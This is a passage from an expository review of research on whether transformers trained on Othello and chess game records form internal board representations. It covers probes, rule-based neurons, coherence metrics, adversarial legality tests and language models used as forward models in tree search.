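The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, but not how it computes the board. A programmer would start from the opening position and apply one update rule after every move, flipping the trapped discs. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, even for a list of 59 moves. Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a group of student researchers examined the network's individual parts in 2024. They conjectured that it combines many separate rules of thumb, each tied to a small part of the board, rather than using a compact procedure like the programmer's.

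### One rule, square by square

In each layer of Othello-GPT, attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and 2,048 neurons then process the activations at the current move. A neuron takes a weighted sum of those activations and, if the result is high enough, adds a fixed vector to them. If that vector points along the probe's direction for "C4 is yours", the neuron shifts the model's representation of C4 towards "yours".

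Finding the occupied squares is the easy part of computing the board, and *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces it to the start of the network. The input marks the square just played, and some attention heads in the first layer pass that information to other moves.

Disc colours are harder to work out. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examines neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421, counting layers from zero). The neuron appears to mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are full.

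The note letters the rows and numbers the columns, the reverse of normal Othello notation, so A4 is on the top edge and the other three squares lie below it. In this position, Black is about to play at the asterisk:

```
    3 4 5 6
A   . * . .
B   . W W .
C   . W W B
D   W B B W
```

The new disc traps B4 and C4 against D4, so both turn black. (It also traps B5 against C6.) White moves next, so the three discs below A4 are the opponent's, and "yours" is correct for all of them. The rule doesn't need to include a check that D4 is full, because D4 is one of the four central squares that hold discs from the start.

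A neuron in layer 0 responds to the move A4 and helps activate L1N421. Another neuron in layer 0, L0N377, blocks L1N421 if B4 is empty. Three attention heads switch L0N377 off when B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. The note does not trace how the network checks C4.

The rule can also be wrong. Suppose D4 and E4 are white and F4 is empty. Black can still play A4 because it captures B5, but nothing in column 4 flips. B4, C4 and D4 stay white, so the right label is "mine". The rule's conditions still hold, and L1N421 pushes the labels for all three squares in the wrong direction.

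This happened in the note's 50 games. In 13 of them, playing A4 left B4 or C4 empty or "mine". The neuron stayed inactive in the six games with an empty square and fired wrongly in the other seven. In one of those seven, the probe classified B4 as "yours" after layer 2, gave no clear answer after layer 3 and was correct after layer 4. The seven mistakes are good evidence for this rule, because a neuron that detected real flips would have stayed inactive in those games too.

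The evidence for the wider conjecture is weaker. In the position where the researcher first noticed the rule, L1N421 accounts for only 20–25% of the change in C4's label between two layers. Two other neurons that favour "yours" for squares below A4 account for part of the rest. The note doesn't test how switching off L1N421 affects the board, or establish whether the network computes the other squares the same way.

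### An automatic search for rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched every layer for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to a series of at most four yes-or-no questions. The questions could draw on 320 facts, five for each of the 64 squares: whether it is mine, is yours, is empty, was the last move, or was flipped by the last move. The fitting procedure used 6,000 games and picked the questions that best separated high activations from low ones.

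Every path through the tree that ends in a high activation gives a rule. For example, a neuron might fire when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". This pattern makes a move to the empty square legal. A neuron with several such rules fires when any of them applies.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The true share of rule-based neurons could be higher, because four questions are too few for some rules. For example, a tree must check six squares to confirm that a move traps four discs.

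Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, several layers at a time. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons instead made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

A narrower test checked whether the neurons respond to the patterns that the trees give. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons for one of these patterns and measured the move's probability in two kinds of position: those where only that pattern was present, and those where only the other one was. These are the results for the 48 squares away from the centre:

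| The move's probability fell below | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The difference shows that the neurons respond to particular patterns. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also detect that it is legal. The table makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers left out the 12 squares next to the centre after getting poor results there. With those squares included, the figures in the first row are 5.8% and 1.5%.

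Most of these neurons belong to the second half of the task, finding the legal moves on a board that the network has already computed. A list of patterns is a sound way to do that. A move in a corner square can trap between one and six discs along each of three lines, so there are exactly 18 patterns, any one of which makes the move legal. A network with a neuron for each pattern would have the true rule for that corner. The suspicion of unreliable shortcuts therefore applies mainly to the earlier layers, which compute the colours and contain fewer neurons that the trees explain well.

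### Copying colours from earlier moves

Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) gives a rival account of how the network tracks colours. According to Singh and colleagues, it found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board. They accept that their method misses such circuits because it describes each neuron separately.

The opening C4, C3, D3, E3 (again in normal notation) shows how copying could work. The white disc on E5 never flips, so its label alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each move. When the network processes E3, its attention heads can read what earlier layers computed at each previous move. A head can get E5's label right by copying it from two moves back, or by copying it from the last move and swapping "mine" with "yours". Copying fails only for discs that have flipped in the meantime, such as D3,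 which White's move to E3 has just turned white.

The two accounts may therefore be compatible. Copying could supply a first guess for most squares, and local rules like the one for A4 could correct that guess where the latest move flipped a disc.

### Is a collection of rules a world model?

Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board affects its moves, but she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use for answering new questions. If the students are right, she argues, the network is closer to Ptolemy's astronomy, which added circles upon circles to predict the planets, than to a modern orrery. Such a network could not adapt to a 10×10 board, for example.

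One reply is that a network of fixed depth has to work this way. To apply the update rule move by move, it would need the finished board after move 30 to start on move 31. But that board exists only in the middle layers, and the early layers at move 31 cannot read it. The network therefore has to process all the moves in parallel, from unfinished results. Fast adding circuits in computer chips also make many small checks in parallel, and they add correctly.

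In principle, a parallel method can be exact. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later study of coherence, cites a proof that transformers with few layers can represent any system with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. One way to use fewer layers is to combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes six rounds for 59 moves. But the combined effect of several Othello moves depends on the board they start from, and a table covering every possible board would be far too large. This is a good reason to expect a small network to learn rules that are usually right instead of an exact method.

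This reply answers the complaint that the rules are local, but the rules still make mistakes. Those mistakes seem to cancel out fairly well, since the linear probes read nearly every square correctly by the middle layers. The rules also appear to contribute to a single shared board. When Singh and colleagues erased the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. If each rule fed its own shortcut to a legal move, we would have no reason to expect a shared board.

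Mitchell's 10×10 example is a demanding test for a network that has no tokens for the extra squares. It would be fairer to keep the normal board and try unusual games. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model does not restrict how a network computes the board. They conclude that Othello-GPT has both a world model, which explains only part of its behaviour, and brittle rules of thumb. For them, the practical question is often whether good performance will carry over to situations unlike the test data.

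### Same position, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues test for a coherent world model using only a network's predictions. They require the network to allow the same continuations after two move lists that lead to the same position, and different continuations after two that lead to different positions.

The lists "C4 C3 D3" and "D3 C3 C4" lead to the same position, with White to move:

```
    B C D E F
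3   . W B . .
4   . B B B .
5   . . B W .
```

White has two legal moves, C5 and E3. If a network gives each a probability of 50% after the first list, but gives C5 only 0.5% after the second, it has failed to treat the two lists as the same position.

The first measure, *compression*, counts such failures. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The researchers sample 30 continuations accepted after one list and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if it accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise. The final score is an average over many positions.

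The second requirement needs two measures. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal after the first list but not the second, and let $B$ contain the shortest of them, leaving out any that merely extend another. Let $\hat D$ and $\hat B$ be the corresponding sets for what the network accepts. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}$$

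One move after the list "C4 C3", Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. After "C4 E3", Black can play F2, F3, F4, F5 or F6, so $B$ is C2, D3 and E6. If a network's only mistakes are accepting D3 after the second list and B2 after the first, its own set $\hat B$ is C2, E6 and B2. C2 and E6 are in both sets, so recall (the share of $B$ that the network found) and precision (the share of $\hat B$ that is correct) are both 2/3.

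The full measures use longer continuations because one move often reveals too little. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 is right in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. If column 1 has room for two more discs on one board and three on another, three more drops into it are legal only on the second board. The program accepts them on both, so its recall is 0.

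For Othello, the researchers used the two networks from the original Othello-GPT study, one trained on random games and the other on championship games:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games does almost perfectly, which is hard to explain if it has only a loose set of shortcuts. But the compression score mostly covers openings, because the researchers used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and random games rarely reach the same board after the first few moves. The network is weakest near the end of a game, where it assigns the most total probability to illegal moves.

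The championship network's compression score of 0.00 overstates its incoherence. The network learned to predict what strong players do, so it should give some legal moves a probability below 1%. The order of moves may also carry information about the players, which would justify different predictions for the same position. Because one disagreement in 30 continuations gives a score of 0, small differences near the 1% threshold are enough to fail nearly every pair.

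### Forced detours

A second experiment avoids most of this problem because it asks only whether the network's preferred moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games by choosing its most probable move. At every turn there was a fixed chance that they would replace that choice with another legal move. The replacement was either random or the legal move that the network considered least likely. The table gives the share of games in which the network made no illegal move:

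| Chance of a detour per move | Championship network, random detours | Championship network, least likely moves | Random-game network, random detours | Random-game network, least likely moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one. The championship network failed in 34% of games when the detours were random, so it failed in roughly three-quarters of the games that had a detour. Its perfect score without detours probably depends on staying on familiar lines, which it can do when it picks every move itself. On positions from real games, its first choice was illegal about 5% of the time, and at that rate most full games would include an illegal move.

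Li and colleagues call a world model *local* if it works only in some situations. The term fits the championship network, whose board seems to be useful mainly in games that resemble its training data.

The detours are a much easier test for the other network. It trained on random legal moves, so a random detour leads to the kind of position it saw in training. Even the legal move it rates least likely is one that random players would choose as often as any other. Its results show that it has learned legal play very well across the kinds of games it trained on, but they provide little evidence about positions that random play would almost never produce.

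Cao and colleagues gave the network, which was trained only on legal games, move lists containing an illegal move. After layer 5, linear probes on its activations could still separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of error: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of errors. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and compares this with legal games. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

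### Why random games teach the rules better

In a random game, every legal move is equally likely, so a network can predict well only if it identifies all of them. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained to imitate them gains little accuracy by distinguishing bad moves from illegal ones.

If a move occurs with frequency $p$ and the network gives it probability $q$, the move contributes $-p \ln q$ to the average training loss. After C4 and C3, each of Black's four legal moves has $p = 0.25$ in random games. Giving one of them a probability 25 times too low adds $0.25 \times \ln 25 \approx 0.8$ to the loss. If strong players chose that move only once in a thousand games, the same error would add about 0.003, so training on their games would hardly correct it.

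Random games also reach more varied positions, where a rule that tracks the discs keeps working but a shortcut that works in popular openings quickly fails.

The championship network also had far less data, which probably explains much of its higher error rate, so the Othello comparison can't isolate these effects. The experiment with directions around Manhattan, also by Vafa and colleagues, offers better evidence. They trained networks on three kinds of taxi route:

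| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The second network was much larger than the first and trained on about ten times as many routes, but it was barely more coherent. The third was the same size as the second and trained on three times as many routes, and it did far better. Variety therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the random walks also provided more data.

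### Enough of the board for legal moves

Even a network trained on random games needs only the parts of the board that affect legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether such networks rely on the whole board when they learn a new task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few examples, and compared their answers for other move lists.

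Training on Othello first did not help the transformer. With or without that training, it gave the same answer about 70% of the time for two move lists that led to the same board. Its score for telling different boards apart was lower with the training, at 0.62 compared with 0.84 without it. All five types of network tested tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. A network trained to output the board itself often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

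Random labels are a strange task because changing one disc can reverse the answer for no reason. Even a network that represents the board perfectly might predict similar labels for similar boards. The top choices of these networks were also legal only about 90% of the time, so they had learned Othello less well than Othello-GPT, whose activations give nearly every disc correctly. Still, the result shows that a network trained to find legal moves may treat two different boards alike if they have the same legal moves.

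## Chess models trained on game records

Like Othello-GPT, a chess model trained on game records receives only moves and must infer where the pieces are. Chess has six kinds of piece instead of one kind of disc, and most of the records come from people who were trying to win. The Othello network trained on games played to win often made illegal moves once it left familiar lines, but it had few training games. Chess models can have far more because players have put billions of games online.

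### Stopping halfway through a move

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, introduced a way to test, without a probe, whether a language model tracks the board. They wrote each move as its starting and destination squares, such as "f1b5", and made each square name one token, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. A researcher can then give the model a starting square and check which destination it predicts. For example, after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, the researcher can add "f1" to test where the model moves White's bishop. The legal destinations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model predicts g1, it may be tracking the wrong kind of piece on f1. If it predicts g2, it may not be tracking the pawn there.

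To test location directly, they put the letter of the piece in front of some of the training moves. In the test, the letter "N" after the same six moves should lead to b1 or f3, where White's knights stand. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games and tested it on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into new games, counting each player's turn as one move:

| The model must predict | Piece chosen in the real game | Other pieces that could move |
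|---|---|---|
| Where the piece stands | 100% | 99.6% |
| A legal destination | 97.7% | 91.9% |

The model did worse on the other pieces, probably because they often had no sensible move and the training games contain few pointless moves. With only 15,000 training games, its accuracy on destinations fell to 74.0% and 65.5%. Adding piece letters to the small training set raised these figures to 88.4% and 80.4%, but with 200,000 games the letters made little difference, so direct information about the board seems to help mainly when games are scarce.

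### The board and the players' skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a representation of the board in the models' activations. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million Lichess games, written in standard algebraic notation and processed one character at a time. This notation provides less information, because "Nf3" omits the square the knight came from. Even so, 99.6% of the smaller model's moves and 99.8% of the larger one's were legal. The larger model scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a training game by the tenth turn.

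A linear probe classified each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece from either side, giving 13 possible labels. The labels depended on who was to move, as in the later Othello work. The best probes were right on 99.6% of squares for the larger model and 99.1% for the smaller, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

Unlike random Othello games, human games also reflect the players' skill. A probe on the trained model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Estimating skill helps predict moves because weak and strong players choose different ones.

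Karvonen then removed pieces from the models' internal representation of the board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Only about 41% of the unedited models' moves were legal, and most of the illegal ones tried to move the missing piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves to 92.0% for the larger model and 90.4% for the smaller.

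Only 85.4% of the edited larger model's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. In one example, a queen could move to the square where a deleted pawn had stood. Such moves are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to find legal moves, because they can't be explained by the model merely not moving the deleted piece, which could be enough to pass much of this test.

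The skill edits had a large effect in unusual positions. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's score against Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen took the difference between the average activations in strong and weak players' games and added it to the network, which raised the score to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of the randomly opened games as weak play, so much of the drop came from the model predicting that weak play would continue.

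### Playing for an illegal move

A legal-move rate is an average, and rare failures barely affect it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for the failures on purpose. They call a model *sound* if no legal game can lead it to an illegal move. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a game $s$, and $m(s)$ the move that the model chooses. Soundness requires

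$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal game $s$ that isn't over. One counterexample disproves it. A sound model may ignore most legal moves, so this standard doesn't penalise a model for predicting only good ones, as the coherence tests of Vafa and colleagues can.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. Each transformer has 12 layers and 86 million weights. Three of the datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

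The standard method trains the model to predict the next token. The main alternative trains it to give equal probability to every piece that can move, and then to every square the chosen piece can reach, so that training pushes the model to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones. The other two methods are these same two with a linear board probe trained jointly with the network.

Each model then played Black in 1,000 games that continued openings from its own training data. White's moves came from an opponent that always plays legally. The strongest opponent tries each legal move $a$ and picks the one that maximises

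$$\max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability that the model gives to the reply $b$. In other words, it steers towards the position where some illegal reply looks most attractive to the model.

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the three largest datasets played legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 models was sound. The strongest opponent beat the next-token model trained on 10 million random games in 97% of games and the one trained on Lichess games in about 39%, although their legal-move rates were almost the same, at 99.86% and 99.85%. The Lichess model's errors cluster in certain positions, which an opponent can find by looking one move ahead. If the errors were spread evenly, the model would get through 40 replies without an illegal move about 94% of the time.

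The Lichess figure rose to 48% when the opponent maximised the total probability of illegal replies instead of the probability of the single most likely one. It rose to 65% when the original opponent faced a model that sampled from its four most likely tokens. Networks with the LLaMA design did no better. The strongest opponent beat the Lichess version in 66% of games.

Balogh and Jelasity also count it as a failure when a model predicts the end of a game that isn't over. For the model trained on 10 million random games, these false endings occurred in 50% of games against the strongest opponent, and illegal moves in 45%. The dataset contains no resignations, so false endings are mistakes about the rules for when a game ends, rather than about how the pieces move.

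The Lichess data are different because 70% of the games stop early, usually when a player resigns after a blunder. A model that predicts an ending at that point may be correctly predicting a resignation. When White played the moves the Lichess model rated most likely, false endings were about seven times as common as illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity report that illegal moves dominate in nearly all other cases. The few exceptions they name do not include the strongest opponent's games against the Lichess model.

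### Unfamiliar openings

The large gap between 97% and 39% is surprising after Othello, where random games taught the rules much better than championship games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that a model trained on good play stays out of trouble by steering back to familiar positions. They tested this by starting the Lichess model's games with random legal moves, 10, 20 or 30 by each player. These are the shares of games in which the next-token models failed:

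| How White chooses moves | 10 million random games | Lichess, familiar opening | Lichess, 20 random moves | Lichess, 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply likely | 97% | 39% | 67% | 86% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 24% | 50% |
| As the model would | 17% | 29% | 20% | 35% |
| The model's least likely legal move | 52% | 7% | 17% | 37% |
| To mislead the board probe | 54% | 6% | 8% | 25% |

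After 60 random moves, the model fails in half the games even against an opponent with no plan. This is consistent with the results of the forced detours in Othello. Karvonen's result suggests that the model also predicts weaker players' moves after such an opening. That could explain bad moves but not illegal ones, since weak players' recorded games contain no illegal moves either.

Playing strength probably accounts for part of the original gap. Against a random opponent, the Lichess model's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 107 for the model trained on random games. A strong player soon checkmates a random one, which ends the test, so it has far fewer moves in which to make an error than a model that plays aimlessly.

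Game length distorts the results for models trained to give every legal move equal probability. The training games have at most 150 moves, and many of these models suddenly break down past that length. The Lichess version failed in 91% of games against a random opponent, but those games lasted about 132 moves on average after the opening. Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as a sign that the models lack an abstract representation of the board that works at any game length. The cause is probably simpler, since these networks learn a separate vector for each place in the input, and training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the longest game. The LLaMA networks encode places differently, and some of them could keep making legal moves past move 150.

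There is also evidence that chess models learn something about the rules beyond their training examples. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a small chess model trained only on games in which nobody is ever in check, about 9% of the full collection. The researchers then gave it new games up to the first check and compared two moves by the same piece, one that legally blocks the check and one that illegally leaves the king under attack. The model preferred the block in 77% of comparisons, against 56% for a ranking by how common each move is. The training games contain a clue, since a piece that shields its king can't legally step aside, but getting from that to blocking a check takes some generalisation. The model still got 23% of the comparisons wrong, so it doesn't apply the rule reliably.

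### Does the network use the probed board?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board recovered by their probes plays little or no causal part in most of the models' predictions. This conflicts with Karvonen's edits, and with those in Othello, where the directions found by Chawla and colleagues also changed the network's moves. They give four reasons:

- The opponent that tries to mislead the probe does mislead it, yet it causes few illegal moves. Against the Lichess model it was the weakest opponent of all.
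- Training the probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy on the Lichess model from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the strongest opponent still won about 35% of games instead of 39%.
- When the Lichess model did play an illegal move against the probe-misleading opponent, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases the probe's board also ruled the move out.
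- Changes to the last layer that would improve the probe's answer are almost perpendicular to changes that would improve the predicted move.

The weakness they share is that the probe reads only the last layer. By then the network has almost finished choosing its move, and it may have no further use for the board. In Karvonen's 8-layer model the board was most readable after layer 6. He also tried editing a single layer at a time:

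| Layer edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves on the altered board | 8% | 23% | 48% | 73% | 86% | 77% | 57% | 43% |

An edit at layer 5 worked nearly as well as the best edit of several layers. An edit at layer 8 barely changed the figure from the 41% measured without any edit. A test restricted to the last layer would therefore have missed the board's role in this model. Hazineh and colleagues' late edits in Othello had failed in the same way.

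The mathematics of the fourth argument shows the limitation clearly. Let $x$ be the activations in the last layer. The network turns them into scores for the next token by a matrix $U$, and the probe turns them into scores for the board by a matrix $P$. With the usual training loss, the two gradients are

$$g_{\text{move}} = U^{\top}(p-y) \qquad g_{\text{board}} = P^{\top}(q-b)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the predicted probabilities for the token and the board, and $y$ and $b$ are the correct answers. Balogh and Jelasity measured the cosine distance between the gradients, which is 1 when they are perpendicular, and got averages from 0.966 to 1.000. But neither formula involves any earlier layer. The result shows that the last layer keeps the board and the next move in separate directions, which is common for unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions. It says nothing about whether layers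 5 to 8, for example, used a board to work out the move.

The result of training the probe with the network also fits this reading. Training the last layer to represent the board more accurately can't improve a calculation that earlier layers have already done. Attaching the probe to a middle layer during training might help more.

The third argument is harder to answer. It suggests that the network often has the information to reject an illegal move but plays it anyway, much as Leela's network can represent the winning continuation and still choose another move. The errors may then come from working out which moves are legal on the board rather than from tracking the pieces. Piece tracking is also imperfect. The separately trained Lichess probe was right on only 92% of squares, excluding those that were empty on both the real and predicted boards.

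On balance, Karvonen's edits are better evidence about causes, because he changed the activations and Balogh and Jelasity did not. Their study does show that a model can be unreliable even when the board state can be read from its activations and guides most of its moves. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models, in the positions where those models fail, would do much to settle the dispute. Hugging Face's *chess-models* page offers 48 of the trained networks for download, but the 24 probes included with them are for the last layer.

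### Teaching the board directly

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the board after every move. The experiment compares how well different kinds of network can track a position when that is their only task. Each output has 75 labels, one for each square and eleven for the side to move, castling rights, en passant and the move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 are right. Because training supplies the correct board, success doesn't show that a network would form a representation of the board by predicting moves.

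A transformer goes back over the whole list of moves at every step. A *recurrent* network keeps a fixed set of numbers and updates it after each move. In the type that Walker and Lyons tested, each layer's update has roughly the form

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the latest move, $h_t$ holds the stored numbers, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the move. This suits the task because the rules of chess also turn one position and one move into the next position. If the stored numbers encode the board, they are a world representation and the update is a forward model, so the two senses of "world model" meet in one network.

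The table compares the transformer with Mamba-3, which was the best of three recurrent designs in most tests. The random games are cut to the same lengths as the human games.

| Approximate weights | Transformer, human games | Mamba-3, human games | Transformer, random games | Mamba-3, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 26.7% | 52.0% | 12.4% | 26.5% |
| 8 million | 74.4% | 98.1% | 39.1% | 81.6% |
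| 18 million | 99.86% | 99.94% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 40 million | 99.96% | 99.99% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

All three recurrent designs clearly beat the transformer at the two smaller sizes. On human games, the difference disappears at larger sizes, where the networks look almost perfect. The largest networks were right at least 99.93% of the time on positions that never occurred in training, so memorised positions don't explain their accuracy.

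Errors return on random games, even though every individual move in them also occurs in the training games and only the combinations are new. At the largest size, the transformer tracked 76.6% of random games shortened to ordinary length without an error, compared with 99.6% of human games, even though it was trained only to track the board. At this size it had also overtaken SLiCE, one of the recurrent designs, which got 96.6% of positions right. Walker and Lyons trained each final network once, so small differences like this may not hold up in another run.

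The form of the matrix $A$ also matters. A diagonal matrix can only scale each stored number separately, so it can't move information about a piece from one number to another. SLiCE normally uses matrices that mix the stored numbers in blocks of eight. Restricting it to diagonal matrices lowered its accuracy on the shortened random games by 5 to 22 percentage points, although the restriction also made the networks smaller.

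These results seem to contradict those of Toshniwal and colleagues, whose transformer scored 97.7% at predicting legal destinations, against 93.4% for an LSTM, an older recurrent network. But the LSTM has a different update rule, and it was trained on 200,000 games without being given the board. The comparison is between particular designs and training tasks, so it doesn't show that recurrence is better than attention in general.

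Full-length random games are harder still. They last 328 moves on average, against 69 for the human games, and the best network got 81% of their positions exactly right. After 500 moves, none of the four largest networks got any position completely right, although each predicted at least 93% of the individual labels correctly. This is partly due to the move counters, because human games rarely last 500 moves and the networks had almost no chance to learn such high move numbers. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, got the whole board right in 87% of positions but both counters right in only 66%.

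## Language models that supply the model for a search

A network that can write down the board after every move could also act as the forward model in a tree search. Language models can fill this role by predicting the next board themselves or by writing a program that computes it.

### Predicting the next board as text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) presents the multi-action-value model (MAV), a transformer that plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex. MAV has 2.7 billion weights and the architecture of Google DeepMind's Gemini language models, but it was trained only on game data and can't hold a conversation.

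A typical training example gives MAV a move and a board, with one token for each square. MAV writes the new board and a list of legal moves with a value for each. If the game is over, it writes the result instead. The correct answers came from existing game programs, including Stockfish, which supplied 54.3 billion move values for chess. Unlike MuZero, MAV learned from the exact next board.

The researchers checked its chess output on Lichess puzzles and on boards with randomly chosen pieces, some of which no legal game could reach:

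| Measure | Puzzles | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| New board exactly right | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Listed moves that are legal | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Legal moves that appear in the list | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Because the boards were random, memorised positions can't explain the high averages. But as with the chess models that Balogh and Jelasity tested, averages this high can hide errors in applying rules that seldom come up, such as en passant.

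### Tree search without a game engine

Schultz and colleagues used MAV in place of code for the game's rules in an AlphaZero-style search. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search gives MAV the text of the previous board and the chosen move. In one call, MAV returns the new board, its legal moves and a value for each move. The search uses the highest of these values as the value of the position.

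MAV has no separate policy, so the search builds its prior from the move values. For the five best moves, the prior is

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_b/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

where $q_a$ is the predicted chance of winning after move $a$, the sum runs over those five moves, and $n$ is the number of legal moves. All other moves get only the last term. The researchers found that $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ worked best. With these settings, three legal moves with winning chances of 60%, 55% and 40% get priors of about 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09. In a position with 35 legal moves, a move outside the top five gets just 0.0014, so a short search will almost never try it.

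As in MuZero, an error in one predicted board carries over into the next. If MAV made independent errors at the rate measured on random boards, a line of ten moves would end on the right board about 96% of the time. The search rejects an answer only if it breaks the expected format, so it would keep searching from a correctly formatted board with a pawn missing. A person could read that board and see the mistake, which isn't possible with MuZero's latent states.

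Search made MAV stronger in all four games. The chess ratings below are anchored to a rating list for computer programs. In the other columns, a basic MCTS with random playouts has a rating of 0, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2988 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
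| 500 | 3131 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 1561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 1602 | – | – |

With 2,000 simulations, the chess program gained 286 Elo points, which gives it an expected score of 84% against MAV without search. Stockfish at its highest setting, with two seconds per move, was rated 3474. The comparison favors MAV, because 2,000 simulations took about 12 minutes per move and the rating list uses fast games.

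In Hex, an ordinary game engine supplied the positions because MAV had not trained enough on tracking the board, so the Hex results don't test MAV as a forward model. For Connect Four and Hex, the version without search also used a cruder way of reading values from MAV's output. That method lowered the rating by about 50 points in chess, so search may not account for all of the improvement in the other two games. The ratings don't include a version of the same chess search that used exact rules, which would have shown how much MAV's errors weakened its play.

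### Search written out as text

Schultz and colleagues also trained MAV to search within a single answer. They built trees up to three moves deep, labelled the positions with Stockfish's evaluations, and turned each tree into text that follows one branch to its end before starting the next. After further training on these texts, the model wrote out its own trees, and the prompt set their depth and the number of moves per position.

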